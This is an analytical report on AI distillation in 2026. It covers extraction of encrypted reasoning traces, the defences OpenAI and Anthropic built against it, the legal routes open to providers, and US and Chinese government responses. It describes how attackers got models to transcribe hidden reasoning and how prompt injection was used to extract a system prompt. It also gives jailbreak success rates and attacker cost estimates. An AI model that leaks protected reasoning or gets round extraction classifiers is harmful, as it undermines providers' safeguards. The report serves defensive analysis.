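The operators exploited the encrypted reasoning traces that some API customers receive and send back with their next request. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had the model write it out as plain text in another. OpenAI stressed that they had not broken its encryption or accessed its stored conversations.

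OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July. The activity grew until 24 and 25 July, when 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern. By 28 July OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users, and it says it fully disrupted the campaign that day.

Four prompts per user over two days is far below any rate limit that ordinary customers would accept. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, notes that the 16,000 prompts were attempts, not successes. But if one in ten had worked, the operators would have had 1,600 traces, more than the 1,000 that Muennighoff and colleagues used to train their student model.

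OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, and monitored its network more widely. It also fixed the bug that let users move encrypted reasoning between conversations. Other companies' models had the same weakness, so OpenAI shared what it knew with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

Hidden reasoning remained vulnerable to extraction after the campaign was stopped. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August. When OpenAI tested the original defences of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, the model revealed its earlier reasoning in more than half of the attempts.

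OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but said it did not know whether all of the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further details "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article included no reply. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US agencies' broader accusations as lacking factual and legal grounds on 9 September, three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

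### Anthropic's defences and their price

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new defences had cut distillers' data harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes how the defences work.

Some of the new defences restrict what customers can do with reasoning Claude has already produced. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, which stops a copier from passing it to an old model with weaker protection. Only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a relay network can't collect it through one customer and extract its contents through another.

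Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. In such systems, a model that uses little compute usually screens every request, and a more thorough one checks only those it flags. If the first model wrongly flagged 2 percent of legitimate requests and the second upheld 4 percent of those mistakes, the system would wrongly block 0.08 percent of legitimate requests. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. The classifier has caught attempts to have earlier reasoning translated into another language, which a filter for exact copies would miss.

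Accounts that keep trying to extract hidden reasoning face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began. Since 24 September it has also charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, this charge means a copier pays for 100 requests per trace instead of one.

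Honest customers pay for wrongly blocked requests too. The rate sounds negligible, but an AI agent may send hundreds of requests while it works on one task. At exactly 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one false block in a task of 200 requests is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

if the errors fall at random. They probably don't. A developer who often asks a model to explain its decisions is likely to meet more of them than one who has it sort complaints. Some developers also had to rewrite software that edited earlier messages.

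Anthropic also says it has given up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It acknowledges that the industry has an incentive to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers. It wants other developers and hosting platforms to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to a model with weaker ones.

### OpenAI's tests of November

OpenAI published its own results on 20 November in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Its researchers set six AI models to extract reasoning from GPT-6 Astra and from GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company had released three days earlier. The attacking models could see only what an outside customer sees, and they changed their approach as the target responded. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates:

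| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI changed several things between the two tests. It used attacks that had worked before to train the model to refuse such requests while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks what the customer sends, and another checks what the model returns. The second also checks tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to outside software, because the model could put its reasoning there instead of in the answer. The service now ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation it came from. If the customer changes an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that came after.

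The model also changed, so the table can't show how much each defence contributed. OpenAI has since begun applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, and comparing that model before and after would better isolate their effect.

Discarding reasoning affects ordinary developers. At step 40 of a task, for example, an agent's software might shorten a long error log from step 5 to save tokens. The model then loses its reasoning from the later steps and has to redo some of it, which costs more, takes longer and may produce a worse result. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without rewriting it, or to shorten it with OpenAI's compression feature, which keeps the later reasoning.

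O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues against hiding the reasoning at all, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and hiding it can let a harmful process run for longer. This objection applies more to OpenAI's policy since 2024 than to the November changes, because API customers had only ever been entitled to summaries. But it shows why a provider can't treat everyone who asks about a model's reasoning as someone trying to copy the model.

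### What the percentages measure

Anthropic and OpenAI measured different things. Anthropic measured how much reasoning was extracted. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that the number of "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before. This figure covers only reasoning tokens, and copiers can still collect ordinary answers, so it does not show a 90 percent fall in distillation overall. It also covers only Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞, and copiers have also reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms.

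Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers used to take 100 million reasoning tokens a week and Anthropic now sees them take 5 million, a fall of 95 percent. If they take another 20 million by a method Anthropic hasn't noticed, the true fall is 75 percent. Anthropic calls its evidence early. The range is also wide. A copier who used to get 10,000 traces would now get 1,000 at one end and 100 at the other. A thousand is perhaps still enough for a narrow skill.

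OpenAI measured how often an attempt succeeds under test conditions. Its attacking models adapted, so the test covered more than a fixed list of known attacks. But it covered only attacks that those six models could generate, and the operators in July used a method that OpenAI called novel. No one outside the company has published a replication.

The success rates allow a rough estimate of how many attempts and accounts a copier would now need. A copier would choose the easier target, which used to be reasoning from earlier requests and is now reasoning from the current one. The success rate for the easier target has fallen from 54 percent to 0.9 percent, so extracting 1,000 traces would take about 111,000 attempts instead of about 1,900. At four attempts per account, as in July, the number of accounts needed rises from about 460 to 28,000, slightly more than in the campaign that Anthropic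 attributed to Alibaba. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, so an operation of that size would be expensive and conspicuous, though not impossible.

Averaging over six attackers may also make the defence look stronger than it is. If all six made the same number of attempts and five of them always failed, the sixth must have succeeded 5.4 percent of the time. A copier who found that attacker's method would need about 18,500 attempts, or 4,600 accounts.

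A low success rate also has to be weighed against false alarms, because a model that refused every request would score zero in OpenAI's test and be useless. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI did not say how often its defences block legitimate requests, so it is impossible to tell whether its 0.2 percent came with more false alarms than Anthropic's reduction.

### What a copier can still learn

Both companies also trained student models to measure how much the full trace helps. Anthropic compared students trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning with students trained on summaries, using SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model fixes real software faults. OpenAI's teacher was a model of GPT-6 Astra's class doing programming and defensive security tasks. Its two students started from the same model, and both later received a short round of reinforcement learning. ExploitBench tests how far a model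 can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test.

| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Anthropic) | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
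| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

OpenAI's figures in the table come from tests that let the students use up to about 520,000 tokens. When the limit was about 16,000 tokens, the order of the students after reinforcement learning was reversed on ExploitBench, where the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 percent and the other scored 13.6 percent. This may be because a student that has learnt to reason at length does badly when it has to stop early.

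Full reasoning helps when a student has room to use it, and OpenAI concluded that protecting it limits the transfer of skills. But the summaries were still useful. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, the difference was 43 problems out of about 400. On SEC-bench Pro, the student with summaries and reinforcement learning scored more than twice as high as the student with full reasoning but no reinforcement learning. A laboratory that can afford to train its student further can therefore make up for some of what the provider withholds. The scores don't show how much either student improved from its starting point, so we can't tell from them what share of the benefit of copying the defences remove.

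Agents expose more than chatbots do because much of their work takes place on the customer's computer. When an agent repairs a program, it has to send the customer's software readable instructions for which file to open, which line to change and which test to run. A copier can record the whole sequence and its results, and learn that the agent read the error message before it searched the code, or that it undid a change after a test failed. The output classifiers check these instructions for hidden reasoning, but they can't remove the instructions themselves.

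Some uses of a model for training don't require its reasoning trace, such as the grading DeepSeek had Claude do. Copiers also ask models to write practice tasks for a student model, and Anthropic says reinforcement learning can require tens of thousands of different tasks. The student develops its own reasoning by practising on them, and the copier needs only a way to check the results. OpenAI's usage policies of 20 November forbid customers to use its models for grading, ranking or creating tasks in order to build a substitute for them, which suggests that the company doesn't expect its technical defences to prevent this.

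### A secret kept from paying customers

Scraping controls restrict who may use a service, while protections for hidden reasoning apply even to customers who pass those checks. A verified bank with a large contract gets the same encrypted trace as a false account in a relay network, and neither should be able to make the model write out the hidden reasoning.

A single request reveals very little in ordinary distillation, but a request for the model to transcribe its protected reasoning can be suspicious by itself. The provider can also compare the reply with the hidden text. OpenAI's new policies explicitly forbid such attempts, even by someone who is acting for another party and trains no model, so the company can close an account without first finding out how the answers were used.

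The same measures do almost nothing against a brand tracker, which has no reason to edit a conversation or send encrypted reasoning back. Only account controls affect both brand trackers and people trying to extract reasoning. Tighter sign-up checks make it harder to assemble 15,000 users for extracting reasoning, and they raise the cost of scraping for a tracker that needs to see what ChatGPT shows logged-in users.

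## Whether contracts and property law protect AI outputs, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and US agencies have named the companies they accuse of copying American models, but by December 2026 no AI developer appears to have sued one of them for it. Anthropic said in February that the campaigns it had uncovered violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. A provider that took such a complaint to a US court would have five main routes:

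| Route | What the provider must prove | Answer scraping | Unauthorised distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | It owns a work with a human author, and the defendant copied it | Weak for the answers themselves | Weak |
| Contract | The defendant accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss | Fits scrapers who accepted the terms | Fits direct customers, but not buyers of resold answers |
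| Computer misuse | The defendant used a computer without authorisation and caused at least $5,000 of loss | Weak on public pages, stronger behind a login | Fits false accounts opened after a ban |
| Trade secrets | The information was valuable because it was secret, and the defendant got it by improper means | Poor fit, since anyone can see the answers | Unsettled |
| Circumvention | The defendant got round a technical barrier that protects a copyrighted work with its owner's authority | Depends on human-made material in the page | Weak |

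### Who owns a chatbot's answer

Copyright would be the most useful right for a provider to have, because it binds even people who have never dealt with the provider. But US copyright protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a machine as its sole author. The Office also considers that someone who only writes a prompt usually has too little control over the result to be its author. A chatbot's solution to a programming problem therefore probably has no copyright owner, though a novelist who has a chatbot correct her spelling still owns the copyright in her novel.

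Even if some answers did qualify for copyright, the provider probably wouldn't own them. Anthropic's terms, for example, give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs, as *License to Distill* points out. That essay is by Variant, an investment firm that sees distillation as a counterweight to the largest AI companies. Variant also considers whether a provider could claim copyright in the model's parameters and treat each answer as derived from them, as a film is from a novel. It expects this claim to fail because the parameters are set by training rather than by a person, and copyright doesn't cover processes.

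A provider with a valid copyright would still face the defence of fair use, which allows some copying for a new purpose. Anthropic used this defence when authors sued it for training on their books. The court accepted it for the training, and Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion. If Anthropic argued for narrower fair use in a case against a distiller, authors who later sued Anthropic could use the same argument.

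### Contracts without copyright

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that much of what providers write in their terms may be unenforceable. They reason that a licence is permission to do something the rights owner could otherwise forbid. If providers own no copyright in their models' answers, they have nothing to license and must rely on contract law alone.

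Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal copyright law overrides ("preempts") state claims that protect the same rights as copyright. Some courts therefore won't enforce a contract term that forbids copying material copyright doesn't protect. Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them. The Vicuna team took ChatGPT's answers from ShareGPT, so OpenAI's contracts with the people who had posted those answers did not bind the team. Henderson and Lemley add that bans on building competing models may violate antitrust law.

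When Henderson and Lemley wrote, providers had enforced their terms by suspending accounts but had never asked a court for damages or an injunction. Henderson and Lemley considered the bans on competition bad policy anyway. They were more concerned that rules against harmful uses might fail for the same reasons, and they wanted legislatures to decide which uses to forbid.

Two rulings on web scraping show how such claims can fail. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (January 2024), a federal judge in California held that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. The terms governed use of the services through an account, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta dropped the rest of its case the next month. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so a chat service can try to avoid the same result by making every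 visitor accept its terms before sending a prompt. It would still have to prove that the scraper saw and accepted the terms.

In *X v. Bright Data* (May 2024), another judge in the same district accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim. As Variant explains, the only loss X described came from the copying and sale of data, and the judge held that copyright law displaced a claim of that kind. X had not shown any loss from the access itself. A contract claim can therefore fail even when users have accepted the terms. A ban on training with an AI service's answers looks much like a ban on copying them, but copyright law doesn't regulate the use of false accounts or shared passwords, which terms can also ban.

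An AI company could probably show a loss from access more easily than X did, because the computing power for every answer costs it money. A scraper who collects 300,000 answers from a free website imposes a cost that can be calculated, as does a copier who gets $1,000 worth of answers from a $200 subscription. But a distiller who pays the full API price has covered the cost of its access, and the provider's real complaint is about what the distiller does with the answers.

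A watermark can provide good evidence of copying, but it doesn't create a legal right to forbid it. The lyrics site Genius hid a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its song texts that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. It then found the pattern in Google's search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law displaced the claim.

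The best reply to Henderson and Lemley on preemption is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which an appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms on a disc of telephone listings that copyright didn't protect. The court reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, restricts only those who accept it. The outcome of a similar case could therefore depend on where the provider sues. According to Variant, courts are also more reluctant to override a contract that two businesses have negotiated than a website's standard terms.

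Anthropic would find it awkward to rely on these replies. When Reddit sued it for scraping in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic argued that the claims were really copyright claims and belonged in federal court. In March 2026, a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court. The ruling helps companies that want to enforce their terms, but it decided only which court should hear the case.

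Henderson and Lemley's argument is strongest against the training ban. It is a much weaker defense for someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names, because a provider can object to the deception without claiming to own the outputs.

### False accounts and computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal law against hacking, allows both criminal prosecution and lawsuits by victims. It deals only with access, and the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people don't violate it by misusing information they were allowed to look up. An API customer in good standing who trains a rival model on the API's outputs therefore probably doesn't violate the Act, even if the contract forbids such training.

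Many scrapers cite *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to tell employers which of their staff might leave. In April 2022, a federal appeals court found that this probably wasn't access "without authorization", since anyone could open the pages without a password. But in November, the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by using contractors who set up false profiles. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

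A chatbot that answers visitors who haven't logged in is a little like a public profile, though a provider could argue that its browser checks show the chatbot isn't open to programs. The provider's case is stronger once it requires a login and has banned the user. Variant notes that courts have treated returning through false accounts after a ban as unauthorised access. The networks of 2026 fit this description closely, because their operators kept replacing the accounts that Anthropic closed.

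The provider must also show at least $5,000 of loss, and courts disagree about what counts. Some accept the cost of investigating an intrusion, so 50 hours of work at $100 an hour would be enough. Others require damage connected with the computer systems, and some plaintiffs who proved unauthorised access have still lost on this point.

An older legal claim, trespass to chattels, covers interference with another person's property, such as a server. Variant expects this claim to be difficult to win against API customers because the provider is selling the capacity they use. The claim would be stronger after an outage like Midjourney's in March 2024, but careful copying doesn't cause outages.

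### Hidden instructions as trade secrets

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law also allows people to take apart a product they obtained fairly to learn how it works. The dispute is over whether querying a model is fair study of a product or theft of its secrets.

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which sells an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. The complaint alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials to enter the service and sent it dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, which are inputs meant to make a model ignore its instructions. Pathway was allegedly trying to obtain the system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide the model's behavior. The claims included computer misuse, circumvention, breach of contract and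 unfair competition.

In June, Pathway asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway argued that OpenEvidence hadn't shown access to any nonpublic information, and that prompting a public interface was lawful reverse engineering. OpenEvidence revised its complaint in August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October because Doximity, another competitor it was suing, had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case, but *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the two companies have since settled. The Pathway case therefore left open whether extracting a system prompt through ordinary questions is theft.

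OpenEvidence could at least point to a specific secret. Ordinary distillation is harder to fit into trade-secret law because, as Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* notes, the copier doesn't need to steal parameters or break into a server. The provider sends out the answers itself, so it would have to argue that a large enough collection of answers amounts to the secrets behind them.

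*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) offers some support for trade secret claims. A scraper had taken more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, and a federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could request a single quote. The quotes came from a secret database, and enough of them reproduced part of it. A student model reproduces behaviour rather than a stored table, and Variant says no court has yet treated extracted outputs as a stand-in for a model's secrets. Hidden reasoning traces seem a better candidate for protection than ordinary answers, because the provider encrypts them and shows them to no one. The argument hardly applies to answer scraping, because a brand tracker collects what the service shows every shopper.

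### Browser checks as locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Its drafters had encrypted films in mind, but Google and Reddit have tried to use it against scraping. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act. If every scraped answer counted as one act, the brand tracker with 300,000 answers a month would owe between $60 million and $750 million for each month, and the provider would not have to prove its losses.

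Both cases concern SearchGuard, a system that Google introduced in January 2025 to check visitors' browsers, much as ChatGPT's website does. In December 2025, Google sued SerpApi, a Texas company that sells search results. Google alleged that SerpApi disguised its automated requests as human ones and shared the authorisation from a browser that passed the check with browsers that hadn't.

A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 20 July 2026, as PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reported. She accepted that Google had adequately alleged circumvention. But she permanently ruled out DMCA claims over most search results, because they consist of links and facts that aren't copyrighted works. Some results also include pictures that Google licenses from others. For these, Google needed to show that it ran SearchGuard with the copyright owners'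 authority, and it had not shown this.

Google filed a new complaint in August that said more about its licences. In its reply, SerpApi (2026) pointed out that Google had not tried to revive its claims over the AI-generated answers in its search results. Those claims are the part of Google's case closest to scraping answers from a chatbot, and they have the same weakness, since a machine wrote the answers. The judge dismissed the new complaint in November. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that she didn't rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful, and that she gave Google until 30 November to correct the faults or lose the case for good.

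Reddit has done better in New York, where it sued SerpApi, the AI search company Perplexity and others in October 2025 for taking Reddit posts from Google's results. The law firm summary *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (Loeb & Loeb, 2026) reports that the judge let most of the circumvention claims proceed. The defendants had argued that SearchGuard couldn't be an access control because people could read the same pages freely. The judge compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors.

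The outcome depended on Reddit's material. People write the posts, Reddit's own staff have written tens of thousands of posts and comments, and the complaint described specific restrictions in Reddit's agreement with Google. But the judge dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, ruling that copyright law displaced them. Reddit still has to prove the allegations that survived.

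The New York ruling also reaches customers of scraping firms. The judge found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard, because it set the parameters and ran the queries through SerpApi's tool. A contract claim would have been difficult to bring against a company that never accepted the terms.

If other courts follow this ruling, a chatbot's browser checks may count as an access control, but only if they protect a copyrighted work. Pages of shared conversations might qualify because they contain users' writing, if those users authorised the protection. A product card with a licensed photograph might also qualify. Restricting access to the answers a distiller wants does not make them copyrighted works, and neither does encrypting a model's reasoning make that reasoning one.

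### Europe allows more by contract

EU copyright also requires an author's own intellectual creation, so purely machine-made answers probably fall outside it. But the EU has a separate database right, which lasts 15 years and forbids taking a substantial part of a collection if its maker invested heavily in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004, in a case about lists of horse races, that money spent creating the contents doesn't count. A company that spends billions on a model may therefore get no database right in the model's answers. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, which excludes most leading AI developers unless a European subsidiary qualifies.

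Contracts may give more protection in the European Union than in the United States. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a dispute over website terms that banned scraping of the airline's flight data, the Court of Justice held that EU database law doesn't stop the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract. National law still decides whether the contract is valid, and competition law also applies. EU trade-secret rules permit reverse engineering only if no valid contractual duty forbids it. A European court could therefore enforce a training ban that some American courts would not, but only against someone who had agreed to it.

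### Defendants who can't be found or reached

Providers often have the weakest claims against the companies they can sue most easily. SerpApi, for example, has an address in Austin and about 42 employees, but Google has twice failed to state a valid claim against it. Claims against the operators of false accounts look much stronger, because those operators have deceived the provider and returned after bans, but the provider may not know who or where they are.

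A plaintiff in the United States can sue unnamed defendants and ask the court to make payment companies or web hosts identify them. That works if the operator used a real bank account. If the operator used a prepaid card, a relay and a recruit's passport, the search may end with the recruit, who was paid to pass an identity check on camera.

Variant describes providers' claims against Chinese laboratories as "a right without a remedy", since a provider could win a judgment but would rarely be able to collect. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that computer misuse charges fit the use of false accounts more directly than trade-secret theft charges, but that indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce, and it recommends sanctions instead. But a large company with business outside China, such as Alibaba, has more to lose from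 an American judgment than a relay operator on Telegram.

A lawsuit would also expose the provider's evidence. For security reasons, OpenAI has withheld the details behind its accusation against Moonshot, but a defendant who appeared in court could demand to see them. The judge could restrict who read them, but the provider would still be telling a suspected copier how it detects copying.

Legal action works best against a known operator who is within a court's jurisdiction and can't afford a long lawsuit. LinkedIn sued the profile scraper Proxycurl in January 2025, and Proxycurl closed in July, citing LinkedIn's "unlimited war chest", according to Bloomberg Law's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They’ve Struggled to Block* (2025). A small firm that scrapes chatbots, or a reseller based in the United States, could face the same pressure even if no court decides who owns the chatbots'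 answers.

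## Government action and the dispute over the harm, 2025 and 2026

American courts can do little about laboratories in China, so AI companies have also taken their complaints to the government. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, a policy researcher asked Congress in May 2025 to criminalize deliberate distillation that breaches a provider's terms.

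On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, set out a formal policy in a memo to federal agencies. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale. He promised that the government would share intelligence with AI companies, help them develop defences, and explore ways to hold those behind the copying accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. President Trump has also ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports.

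| US measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, April 2026 | Promises intelligence sharing and help with defences | Policy, with no penalties of its own |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Would name distillers publicly and allow sanctions | Through committee in April, apparently not yet law |
| AI Cyber Defense Act, October 2026 | Would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance | Proposed |
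| Commerce Department rule on overseas data centres | Requires licences to give Chinese companies large amounts of advanced US computing power | In force since 19 November |
| Trade restrictions on Megaspeed and six other companies | Require licences for exports to them, with a presumption of refusal | Published on 25 November |

H.R. 8283 would give the government 180 days to identify the organisations behind copying campaigns, including suppliers of fraudulent accounts. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The president could also freeze their assets but would not have to. Just Security considers that discretion useful, because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a laboratory stops copying.

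The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government had put nobody on the Entity List for distillation by October. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the November additions are companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that officials consider likely to divert advanced chips. None of them is a developer accused of distillation, but one such developer, Z.AI, was already on the list. The Commerce Department added it in January 2025, under its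 other name, Zhipu AI, for helping to modernise China's military. Twenty months later, US agencies accused it of distilling American models. A listing makes suppliers refuse to sell to a company, but it doesn't help a provider recognise that company's staff when they connect through a relay.

None of these measures targets answer scraping, and they pose little risk to a brand tracker in New York. But sanctions on suppliers of fraudulent accounts could affect scrapers who buy from them.

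### Sharing evidence with competitors

Kratsios also promised to help AI companies coordinate their defences, but antitrust law restricts some agreements and information sharing between competitors. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that companies were sharing little about distillation because they weren't sure what the law allowed.

A court would probably accept a narrow exchange of security data after weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. Company lawyers want more certainty than that, so the Law Reform Institute, a policy group, asked the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission for a statement like the one they issued on cybersecurity information in 2014. Congress wrote the 2014 position into law in 2015. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, August 2026) backed a bill that would similarly protect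 cooperation on AI security.

The two agencies are revising their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They do not appear to have issued any guidance on distillation by early December. The administration dismissed one request from AI companies as "moat-digging", but those companies wanted permission to slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Exchanging the network addresses of a known relay is much easier to defend. An agreement to refuse the same customers would be riskier because it could look like a boycott.

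### China's response

China's Ministry of Commerce has threatened to retaliate. On 27 July, after US officials talked of investigations and sanctions, it promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests. In September it promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry did not say what the measures would be. Just Security considers limits on critical minerals the most serious possibility, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

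The ministry also disputed the facts in July, arguing that Chinese and American models come out too close together for copying to explain Chinese progress, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Release timing is weak evidence either way. A short gap between releases doesn't rule out copying, because a laboratory can add copied answers near the end of training, and MiniMax allegedly redirected half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day.

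### Lost investment and weakened chip controls

The economic complaint is that copiers avoid most of the cost of research. In an interview for CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, said he feared that China would stay six to 12 months behind the United States and copy its models for 5 to 10 percent of the cost. If American investors then lost patience, he argued, China could use the money it had saved to overtake the United States.

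Harrigan's percentages are his own, and nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of the revenue American companies have lost. That loss would depend on how many users of cheap Chinese models would otherwise have paid for Claude or ChatGPT. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Kratsios acknowledges in his memo that the copies don't match the full abilities of the originals, but says the copiers can sell them for less.

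The other strategic complaint is that copying can weaken US export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to preserve the American lead in computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. An American laboratory may use huge amounts of computing power to teach a model to solve programming problems by trial and error. A copier who trains on the solutions gets some of the benefit without the chips. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic used this argument in July 2026 to call for tighter export controls.

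Distillation weakens export controls on chips but doesn't make them pointless, because copiers still need chips to train their student models and serve customers. The US government has also weakened the controls. In January 2026, it began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

Officials have sometimes attributed the same model to both distillation and banned chips. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). The official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If Moonshot did both, we can't tell from Kimi K3's performance how much each contributed.

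Just Security adds a military concern, citing dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts show that the army wants those models, but not which of their abilities came from American models.

### Are the copies less safe?

Kratsios's memo says that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they produce. This is a claim about both how the accused firms' models behave, which outsiders can test, and why they behave that way.

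Tests of DeepSeek's models support the claim about behaviour. In January 2025, researchers at the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to make several models answer 50 harmful requests, using an automated method to get past refusals:

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters (Meta) | 96% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% |
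| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% |

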